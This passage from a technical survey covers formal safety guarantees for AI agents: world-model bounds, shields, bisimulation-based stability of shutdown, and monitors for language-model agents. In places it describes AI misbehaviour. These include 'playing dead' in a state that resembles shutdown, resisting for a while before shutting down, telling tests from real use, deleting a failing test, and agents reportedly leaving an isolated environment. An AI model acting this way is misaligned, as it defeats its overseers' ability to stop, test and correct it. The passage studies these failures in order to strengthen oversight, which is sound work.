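D is the largest KL divergence, over all states and actions, between the true next-state distribution and the model's, and U is the range of satisfaction in one step. For γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and U = 1, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵. The total then has a range of 100, so η = 0.1 is 0.1 per cent of that range. Accepting a loss of 10 per cent of the range raises the limit to only 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹.

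The first limit is strict. If one action has the same effect as tossing a fair coin, for example, the model's probability of heads must be correct to within about 0.000000025. Measuring the probability that precisely would take about 1.5 quadrillion tosses.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. By the simulation lemma, an agent that could plan perfectly in the model would lose at most 0.1 with a total variation error of 0.000005, which is 200 times larger than the condition allows. Berdoz and Wattenhofer need more accuracy because their agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and estimation errors can make it lose a little at every step. Their planner simulates several outcomes of each action, repeats this for each action that could follow, and so on, and asks a sample of citizens to rate the results. With the numbers above, it would have to look more than 1,350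 steps ahead, and the number of simulated futures multiplies at each step, so the calculation is possible in principle but not in practice.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer themselves doubt that such a policy could be the main tool for social decisions. They add that measuring a world model's accuracy exactly requires knowing the true probabilities, so designers would have to use a cautious estimate.

### Filtering a black-box policy

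Their more practical proposal is to let some other agent choose, perhaps one built on a language model, and use the world model only to block destructive actions. An action is destructive if even the best possible policy afterwards has an expected total below a chosen minimum ω. The filter permits an action only if

estimated value of the action ≥ γω + U_max + α

U_max is the highest satisfaction possible in one step. Including it prevents a large immediate benefit from making up for a ruined future. The margin α covers errors from the world model, sampling and looking only a limited number of steps ahead. The filter blocks every action that doesn't pass, as a classical shield does, but if no action passes, the agent stops.

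The theorem holds for a world model of any quality, because a worse model only makes α larger, but α grows quickly. With γ = 0.99 and satisfaction between 0 and 1, the world model's part of α reaches 100 when D is 0.00005, which for the coin is an error of half a percentage point. The filter then blocks every action, because no action can have an estimated value above 100. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor model will eventually make the filtered policy refuse to act.

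The guarantee is also weaker than the word "destructive" suggests. It concerns the expected value of the next state, so an action with a 1 per cent chance of ruin can pass if its other outcomes are good enough. The error probability δ applies to each decision separately, so the chance of at least one wrong decision rises with the number of decisions. Stopping is safe only where doing nothing is safe, which is doubtful for a government in a crisis.

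### Measuring how much two environments differ

The bounds so far compare two MDPs with the same states. A new environment may have states that the old one lacked, so a more general comparison has to work out which states correspond. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, developed a measure that makes this possible, called bisimulation distance. In one common version, the distance between states s and t is

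d(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(s, a), P(t, a))]

W is the Wasserstein distance between two next-state distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance it moves. Two states are therefore close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are also close to each other. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, one computes it by setting d to 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

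The distance between two MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the closest state in the other.

For example, suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and then switch itself off. In the "start" state, waiting gives a reward of 0, while delivering gives a reward of 1 and leads to an absorbing "off" state with reward 0. With γ = 0.9, the distance between "start" and "off" is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because the rewards for delivering differ by 1 between the two states, but delivering leads to "off" from both.

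The measure reflects only differences that eventually affect rewards. On the building site, "arrived" and "broken" both give zero reward forever, so the distance between them is 0. Rain that quadruples the risk of breaking on the ledge therefore produces an MDP at distance 0 from the original. For the distance to reflect the change, designers would have to give "broken" a different reward from "arrived".

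### When near-optimal agents still shut down

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, use this distance to ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment also accepts it in a similar one. They mark some absorbing states as safe, such as those where the agent is off. A policy is η-optimal if its value at every state is within η of the optimum. An MDP is (N, η)-safe if every η-optimal policy reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps from any starting state.

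The parcel robot meets this definition. A robot that delivers with probability p at each step has a value of p/(0.1 + 0.9p), and the optimum is 1. To stay within 0.1 of the optimum, p must be at least 0.47, so the robot shuts down after at most about 2.1 steps on average.

Their Theorem 5.7 covers any (N, η)-safe MDP M. It states that there is some δ > 0 such that a second MDP M′ is (N + 1, η/2)-safe if

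- the distance between M and M′ is below δ, and
- every unsafe state of M′ is more than √δ away from every safe state of M′.

The conclusion covers only policies within η/2 of the optimum, while the assumption covers all those within η. The extra step and the factor of one half are chosen for convenience, because for a small enough δ the same proof works for N plus any small amount and for a tolerance just below η.

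The proof has four main steps:

1. Merge all states of M that are at distance 0 from each other. This doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown.
2. Choose δ so small that each state of M′ is close to only one merged state. A policy in M′ then has a counterpart in M. Values change little, so a policy within η/2 of the optimum in M′ has a counterpart within η of the optimum in M.
3. Compare the transition probabilities. Moving probability x between states at least √δ apart costs at least x√δ. The total cost is at most about δ, so x is at most about √δ.
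4. The expected time to shutdown depends continuously on these probabilities, so a small enough δ changes it by at most 1.

The theorem doesn't give a value for δ, and δ may be tiny. Suppose a near-optimal agent shuts down with probability 0.01 at each step, so that N = 100. Lowering this probability by 0.0001 raises the expected time before shutdown to 101 steps. The third step of the proof then requires √δ to be at most about 0.0001, so δ can be at most about 10⁻⁸.

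### Playing dead

The theorem is false without the second condition. Gunter and colleagues prove this by adding a state that closely resembles "off" but that the agent can return from. They call entering this state "playing dead", after digital organisms that behaved similarly in evolution experiments.

The parcel robot shows why the distance alone isn't enough. In one changed environment, the door sticks, so one delivery in a hundred leaves the robot at the start. In another, delivering leads to "asleep" instead of "off". A sleeping robot earns nothing, but at each step it wakes at the start with probability 0.001. The last column covers robots within 0.05 of the optimum.

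| Change | Distance from the original MDP | Distance from "off" to the nearest unsafe state | Expected steps to "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking door | 0.0009 | 0.10 | At most 1.5 |
| Sleep instead of "off" | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | Infinite |

Both changes are the same size, and √0.0009 is 0.03. The sticking door therefore leaves "off" far enough from every other state, but the sleep state is much too close to "off". Making the robot wake less often doesn't help. With a wake-up probability of one in a million, the new MDP is only about 0.0000009 away from the original, and the robot still never shuts down.

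In this example, as in the one published by Gunter and colleagues, no action leads to "off" any more, so no policy can shut the robot down, including the near-optimal policies their conclusion is about. The example is more worrying if the robot can choose between sleeping and "off". Sleeping is worth about 0.009 and "off" is worth 0, so the optimal robot always sleeps. The difference is so small that a robot within 0.05 of the optimum might do either, but the MDP is no longer (N, η/2)-safe for any N.

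Playing dead goes undetected because the distance discounts the future. The difference between "off" and "asleep" typically shows only after about 1,000 steps, when it adds almost nothing to the distance. An undiscounted distance would detect it, but is too sensitive to small errors. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer et al., 2025) studies such a distance for Markov chains whose states carry labels. In one of its examples, the chain never leaves the first state, but at each step it leaves the second with probability ε for a state with a different label. The distance between the first two states is 0 when ε = 0 and 1 for any larger ε.

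This matters to anyone who simplifies a model by merging states that look alike. If nobody saw the robot wake up during testing, "asleep" and "off" are equivalent in the estimated model, and an engineer might merge them. Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter test. Two states are robustly equivalent if the random moves of two runs, one starting from each state, can be paired so that the runs are certain to end up in the same state. "Asleep" and "off" fail this test because, in the estimated model, each run stays in its starting state forever.

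*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026), by the same team, proves that equivalent states pass the test exactly when small errors in the probabilities can cause only small changes in the distance. It extends the result to states that are not equivalent and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for checking any pair. In the paper's experiments, the check took little extra time compared with calculating the distance. The check covers only Markov chains, so designers would have to fix the agent's policy before using it.

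### What the stability theorem leaves out

The theorem of Gunter and colleagues starts from an MDP in which every near-optimal policy already shuts down. It preserves an existing incentive to shut down rather than creating one. Designers also need to know the reward function the agent pursues, so the theorem gives no protection if training has produced a different goal from the one they assumed.

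The definition of safety concerns only whether the agent eventually shuts down, so an agent that resists for a while first can satisfy it. Gunter and colleagues also note that adding a small chance of shutdown to every transition makes any MDP "safe". With a chance of one in a million per step, the agent shuts down within a million steps on average, but the definition doesn't restrict what it does before then.

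The distance also takes a lot of computation. For two MDPs with 1,000 states each, the worst-case formula gives roughly 10¹⁶ operations per action, before counting the repeated rounds of calculation. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the distance between the new MDP and the old one is not zero.

### Fixed policies such as language models

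The second result of Gunter and colleagues, Theorem 6.5, uses neither the reward function nor the bisimulation distance. It covers a single fixed policy, such as a trained language model. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input inside the model) and facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce. Safety is the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state. Testers can estimate this probability by running the agent many times.

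The theorem shows that a small change can make this probability jump up but not down. It can jump up because an agent stuck in an unsafe state will eventually shut down if the change adds even a tiny chance of shutdown at each step. For small enough changes, the loss of safety is at most

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states) × (size of the change)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. In the long run, the probability that the agent is in one of these states is multiplied by about λ at each step. With λ = 0.99, the bound is 100 × 101 = 10,100 times the number of safe states times the size of the change.

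The size of the change adds up all differences in transition probabilities, plus a term for shifted embeddings:

½ × (number of states) × b × (sum of all shifts)

The number b limits how fast the model's token probabilities can change as an embedding moves. Suppose b is 1, there are 1,000 states of which one is safe, and the transition probabilities stay the same. The embeddings could then shift by only about two trillionths each on average if the loss of safety is to stay below 0.01.

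The pairing argument for errors over a run gives a much tighter bound here. If each embedding shifts by at most 0.0002, the next-state distribution in each state changes by at most 0.0001. If it takes 100 steps on average to settle whether a run will end safely, the loss is at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, however many states there are. Testers can estimate this average from the same runs in which they measure safety.

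Playing dead is impossible in this setting only because the theorem assumes that the safe states remain absorbing. This measure compares the probability of reaching each individual state, so sending the agent to a sleep state instead of "off" also counts as a large change.

Gunter and colleagues warn that their bound may be too weak to allow more than small changes, and that b may be very large for a real model. They expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of test inputs and real inputs move further apart. Testers can at least measure this distance directly.

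## Partial observation, incomplete models and language-model agents

The bounds on a change of environment compare one MDP with another, so using them requires writing down an MDP with the right states. This is difficult for real agents, which observe their surroundings through unreliable sensors, remember things, change as they learn, and run on computers that they can sometimes affect. Adding states solves some of these problems but makes the model larger.

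### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a set of observations and, for each state, the probability of each observation. The agent receives an observation instead of the state. To choose well, it has to keep a belief, which gives each state a probability in light of everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

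b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the ledge on the building site may be icy. A slow crossing breaks the robot with probability 0.01 on a dry ledge and 0.5 on an icy one. The robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that the ledge is icy, and its camera correctly reports whether it is icy nine times out of ten.

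| "Dry" reports so far | Belief in ice | Risk of a slow crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

If the designers accept a risk of at most 0.02 for a crossing, the robot has to look twice. Looking changes nothing, so it would have no value in an ordinary MDP, but here it makes a safe crossing possible. The table assumes that errors in the two reports are independent. If dirt on the lens causes the errors, the second report repeats the first, and the risk stays at 0.023.

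A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, so the definitions of value and safety carry over. MDP algorithms often don't carry over, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and threshold, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above the threshold. They proved the same for policies that must avoid a set of states.

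The argument holds even for a robot that observes nothing. Its policy is a list of actions, each of which changes the belief in a fixed way. A program can try longer and longer lists and will eventually find a good one if one exists. If none exists, there is no general rule for when the program should stop. Probabilities can take infinitely many values, so even a small POMDP can simulate a computer with unlimited memory. A general stopping rule would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can solve.

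The theorem is about finding a good policy, and checking one is much easier. If a robot has a fixed controller with ten memory settings and its world has four states, the robot and its world form a Markov chain with 40 states, and a model checker can compute the robot's risk. A deadline makes the search for a policy finite, but hardly practical. With two actions and two observations, there are about two billion deterministic policies for five steps, and the number for ten steps has 308 digits.

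Requiring zero risk also helps, because the agent then needs to track only the set of possible states. For n states there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, but this limit grows from 1,023 for 10 states to about 10³⁰ for 100. The backward marking behind the classical shield works on these sets if a set counts as bad whenever it contains a bad state. The result can be very cautious. If the camera has any chance of error, the agent can never rule out ice, however often the camera reports a dry ledge.

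### Perception errors

The belief calculation requires the probability of each observation in each state. For a camera, this would require modelling every image a scene might produce. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this by having the neural network that interprets the image return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

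The designers build these sets by conformal prediction. They collect calibration images whose true states they know, and score each image by how implausible its true state is according to the network. With 1,000 images and an error rate α of 0.05, they take the 951st lowest score as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95.

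The shield then permits only the actions it would permit in every state in the set. If an image could show either the middle of a path or its edge, the robot may do only what is safe at both. A lower α makes the sets larger and leaves fewer actions, sometimes none.

The underlying shield assumes perfect perception. It permits an action if the lowest achievable risk over the next n steps is at most a fixed limit λ. Unlike the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, it applies the same limit everywhere. Scarbro and colleagues prove that an agent with perfect perception then reaches a bad state within n′ steps with probability at most

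1 − (1 − λ)^n′

With λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.63. Lowering it to 0.01 requires λ = 0.0001. The look-ahead n doesn't appear in the formula, and Scarbro and colleagues show that a longer look-ahead does not improve the guarantee in general, although it may help in a particular system.

The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. Suppose a one-way tunnel of ten steps leads to the ledge, and the shield checks only three steps ahead with a limit of 0.005. The shield lets the robot enter the tunnel but later blocks every action. Such a block is a useful early warning if a vehicle can hand control to a person, but otherwise it is a failure of the shield.

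For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker, local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen action leaves some policy that keeps later risk within λ, provided that perception is perfect from then on. The guarantee would follow easily if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images the shielded agent sees. But the agent's actions affect which images it sees. For example, an aircraft that has drifted towards the edge of a taxiway sees images that may be rare in a calibration set collected near the centre line. Even if the distributions match at every step, with an α of 0.05, up to five in 100 prediction sets will miss the true state on average.

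In Scarbro and colleagues' case study, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The new shield could reduce the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with shields built for perfect perception. They calculated these probabilities with a model checker, but the model's error rates came from measurements of the network, so the results are estimates.

### Memory and learning

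An agent with memory fits into an MDP if the state includes the contents of the memory. Each bit of memory doubles the number of states, so ten bits turn the four states of the building site into 4,096. Tracking a deadline also adds states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a monitor for self-driving cars and language-model agents, includes a traffic rule that requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The car's control system runs ten cycles per second, so the monitor needs 101 countdown states, plus one state for "no deadline running" and one for "violated". The combined model can have 103 times as many states as the original, and two such rules can multiply the number by more than 10,000.

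A language model with fixed weights chooses each token based on the text in its context, so it is a memoryless policy if the state includes the whole context. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context length of 100,000 tokens give 10^500,000 possible full contexts. If the agent keeps learning, the state must also include its weights, and a billion 16-bit weights have about 10^4,800,000,000 possible settings.

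The policies a guarantee covers determine whether the model must include the agent's memory and weights. A shield's guarantee covers every policy, so the shield's designers can leave both out. A guarantee for one particular agent needs the agent's memory in the state, and also its weights if the agent keeps learning.

### An agent inside its own environment

An MDP gives the agent a fixed set of actions and places its computation outside the environment, so thinking takes no time, uses no power and leaves no trace that anything else could affect. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controls, and can hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't have a complete model of it, and she is made of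 the same material as everything else, so events can change her and she can change herself.

Every physical agent is in Emmy's position. One consequence is delay. Wang and colleagues' monitor takes about a tenth of a second to check a self-driving car, and at 50 kilometres per hour the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. A model can include such delays, but it is harder to include everything the agent might do to its own software, its shield or the computer that runs both. The three-state robot could disable its off switch only because the model had an action for it. If the designers had left that action out, they could have proved that the robot always remains stoppable, even if a real robot could disable the switch.

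One remedy is to restrict the real agent until it matches the model, for example by allowing it only a short list of tools. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, do this with a program that intercepts each tool call, works out the state it would lead to, and either executes the call or blocks it and tells the agent why. They assume that an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can't bypass or disable this program, so the proof depends on ordinary computer security. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents under test at OpenAI had acted outside an environment assumed to be isolated that July. Anyone relying on a model that omitted this transition would have been misled.

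Demski and Garrabrant describe open problems, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it and how it can trust a successor more capable than itself, but they don't offer a replacement for the MDP. Until someone solves these problems, a safety proof has to assume a boundary between agent and world. Engineers can test that assumption by attacking the boundary.

### Who labels the bad states

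Everyone agrees that "broken" is bad in the building site example, but for a household robot someone has to decide which states are unsafe. Wang and colleagues assume that experts in the field do this. One of their rules forbids the robot to be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover a child who comes into the kitchen two minutes after the robot leaves. A proof that the robot obeys the rule doesn't show that the child is safe, and the model may not even include a child.

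Sometimes a program has to apply the label, and the program can be wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider an agent that is forbidden to send messages about a certain company to an outside service. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of being about the company and another 0.25. If the monitor treats anything below 0.5 as harmless, it allows both messages. But the probability that at least one is about the company is 0.59 if the two are independent, and can be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

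Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the higher figure, since nobody knows how the classifier's errors are related. In principle, a linear program can compute this figure. The variables are the probabilities of every combination of facts, the constraints fix the probability of each single fact, and the program maximises the probability of a violation. With 30 uncertain facts there are about a billion combinations, so the team solves a simplified problem that tracks only single facts and pairs, which needs 465 numbers. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, but it can be higher, so the monitor may block harmless actions.

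Assuming that a tool's failures are independent would be dangerous when an agent uses the tool repeatedly. If a tool that removes personal data fails 5 per cent of the time, two independent passes both fail in 0.25 per cent of cases. But if the second pass misses whatever the first missed, such as an unusual name, both fail in 5 per cent of cases.

The bound depends on measured failure rates, for which the team uses Clopper-Pearson intervals. It also assumes that attackers can't influence when the tools fail. This is a strong assumption, because an attacker who knows how a detector works will look for text it misses. Solko-Breslin and colleagues justify this assumption for tools that receive only trusted input or resist such manipulation, and otherwise take it as given. The limit, as they state it, applies to the action under review. Risks can therefore add up over many permitted actions,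 as under a δ-shield, unless the rule also counts earlier violations. In tests with agents that use a command line or other tools, the method gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

Some harms don't correspond to any set of states. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both lead to the state "dead" with probability 0.2, so a safety threshold on that probability can't distinguish them. But 10 per cent of all patients given the second treatment are killed by it when they would have survived untreated.

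The designers could add "died of a reaction" to the model as a separate bad state. This would distinguish the two treatments, but it would also count patients who would have died anyway. No state that a patient passes through records whether they would have survived untreated. Measuring this kind of harm requires a causal model, which specifies what would have happened under other actions. The transition probabilities of an MDP don't determine that.

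### Markov models of language-model agents

Engineers can model an agent built on a language model by writing the model themselves or by learning it from records of the agent's behaviour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes both approaches. The model's states include the task's progress, the agent's memory and its earlier tool calls, and labels mark facts such as "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". In a model they write themselves, engineers can represent the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, so that a proof holds whatever the language model produces, as with a shield. A model learned from records describes how the agent usually behaves, and the reliability of its results depends on the sample.

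*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP while the agent runs. The actions are the agent's tools, and the probabilities are those of each outcome of a tool call, such as a program passing its tests. After each update, the model checker Storm recalculates quantities such as the highest achievable probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps to the end. Koohestani applied the system to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The study shows that the approach is feasible but doesn't measure whether it makes the agent safer. Developers also have to define the states by hand.

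A successor, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the states as well. It records variables such as the number of files written and whether the tests passed. A program then looks for the yes-or-no question about these variables that best predicts which tool the agent will use next, splits the records by the answer, and repeats this within each group. The final groups become the states. This is a sensible way to summarise behaviour, but it may merge two situations in which the agent picks the same tool even when one is much more dangerous than the other.

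The system also treats transitions it has never observed as impossible. This suits its other purpose of flagging unusual runs, but it is the wrong default for a safety proof, because an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 observations of an action could still have a probability of 0.3 per cent.

Koohestani and colleagues suggest a warning when the lowest possible probability of failure exceeds a threshold. They regard such figures as conservative, but this minimum assumes that the agent always picks the best tool. An agent that chooses badly could be almost certain to fail even when the minimum is zero. A safety guarantee needs the highest probability of failure, V_max. In a test with 1,000 normal runs and 1,000 altered ones, the system detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but with many false alarms for the latter. The team has planned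 but not yet built a procedure to split states that merge different behaviour.

ProbGuard, which first appeared in August 2025 as *Pro2Guard* (2025), has the most detailed results. It works in four steps:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination is a state.
2. The program records runs of the agent and counts the transitions between states. It usually adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible, so that rare events don't get a probability of zero.
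3. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

The result is a Markov chain because the counts include the agent's choices. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", which gives an estimated probability of 0.17. If the steps are independent, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.23.

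Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that used the language model GPT-4o mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
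| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most accidents mainly by keeping the agent from doing much, since at least 87 per cent of runs ended with neither an accident nor a completed task. The warning looks better when measured by unsafe runs per completed task. This ratio was 0.68 without a monitor, 0.25 with stopping at θ = 0.9, and 0.29 with warning at the same threshold, and warning led to more than four times as many completed tasks as stopping. A designer who needs a low absolute number of accidents would still prefer to stop the agent.

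In the driving tests, which used a conventional self-driving system without a language model, the monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation. But one collision warning came 0.34 seconds ahead and one red-light warning 0.01 seconds ahead, which is too late to act. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised a false alarm in every safe run.

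Wang and colleagues make clear that these results are estimates. They used 30 recorded runs per task. To be 95 per cent confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough, but only with a method that assumes unobserved transitions are impossible. An error of 0.1 is also large for a safety guarantee, because if the calculated risk is 0.05, the true risk could be 0.15. These figures don't cover what happens after a warning, because the agent's behaviour may no longer follow the chain learned from its earlier runs.

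### Whether the records fit a Markov chain

Recording more runs does not help if the model's states leave out something that matters. Suppose a programming agent runs a test that fails half the time. After one failure it edits the program and tries again, and after two failures in a row it deletes the test. In 100 runs, the test will fail a first time in about 50 and a second time in about 25, and the agent will delete it in those 25. If the model has only one state for "test failed", it gives deletion a probability of 25/75, or one third, after any failure.

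The chain correctly predicts that the agent will delete the test in a quarter of all runs, and that the probability of deletion after a first failure is one half. But it also gives one half after a second failure, when deletion is certain. A monitor using these estimates that intervenes at a risk of 0.6 would never act. Adding the number of consecutive failures to the state fixes the model, but someone has to notice the problem first.

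*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests of whether a chain's states are adequate. The first compares the chain with a more complex one, in which the next state also depends on the previous state, and checks whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. The second compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the records. On 15 artificial datasets that needed the more complex chain, the first test rejected the simple chain every time and the second never did. Agreement between the chain and the records on how often and how quickly an agent succeeds is therefore weak evidence that the states are adequate.

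When the artificial data came from a simple chain, the method estimated the probability of success within any given number of steps with an error of at most about 0.05 on runs not used for fitting. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives no such results for real agents and states that its experiments do not prove that their records are Markov. Applying the tests to real programming agents first requires stable definitions of what counts as a step and which features describe it. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that their error bounds don't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

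### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to extend such proofs to advanced AI came from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
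- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model

These correspond closely to the parts of a guarantee for an MDP. The world model is M, the specification combines φ and ν, and the AI system supplies the policies. The world model can be a set of models, as in a robust MDP, rather than a single exact one, and the guarantee can be a bound on a probability rather than complete certainty. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its proposed plans or restrict its actions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter for a black-box policy has a similar structure.

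The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple set up with a budget of £59 million. The plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, use AI to help write the models and proofs, and test the result in applications such as managing electricity grids. The intended product is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what other AI systems propose to do.

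In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof about the physical world is much weaker than a proof about a program. A computer follows the rules of its programming language almost exactly, but a model of the world is an approximation. He argues that the threats people fear most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions and keep inspecting the equipment.

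Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but argues that a useful model can leave out most of the world as long as it covers what the specification depends on. The shields for drones and simulated quadrotors support this. Their models leave out nearly everything, but the proofs hold because the models allow for every movement relevant to the specification.

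The reply is less convincing for the threats Dickson has in mind. A model can replace unknown details with pessimistic assumptions, but these make the shield stricter. If nobody can predict the effect of a new molecule on the body, a pessimistic model must classify almost every new molecule as possibly lethal, and the gatekeeper will block most medical research along with the weapons. The proposal therefore looks promising for well-understood machines and for narrow rules about what software may do, but much less promising for an agent with open-ended tasks.

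By 2026 the components existed mostly in isolation. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how engineers validate AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring, an area that includes AgentGuard, offer local safeguards. These safeguards do not connect requirements, simulation, evidence from operation and documents that an auditor can check. The monitor built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues comes closer than most, because it has a model of what each tool does, a formal rule and a proven bound. Its world model covers files, messages and tool calls, so it can limit the probability that an agent leaks a confidential document, but it cannot detect whether the agent's advice is harmful.
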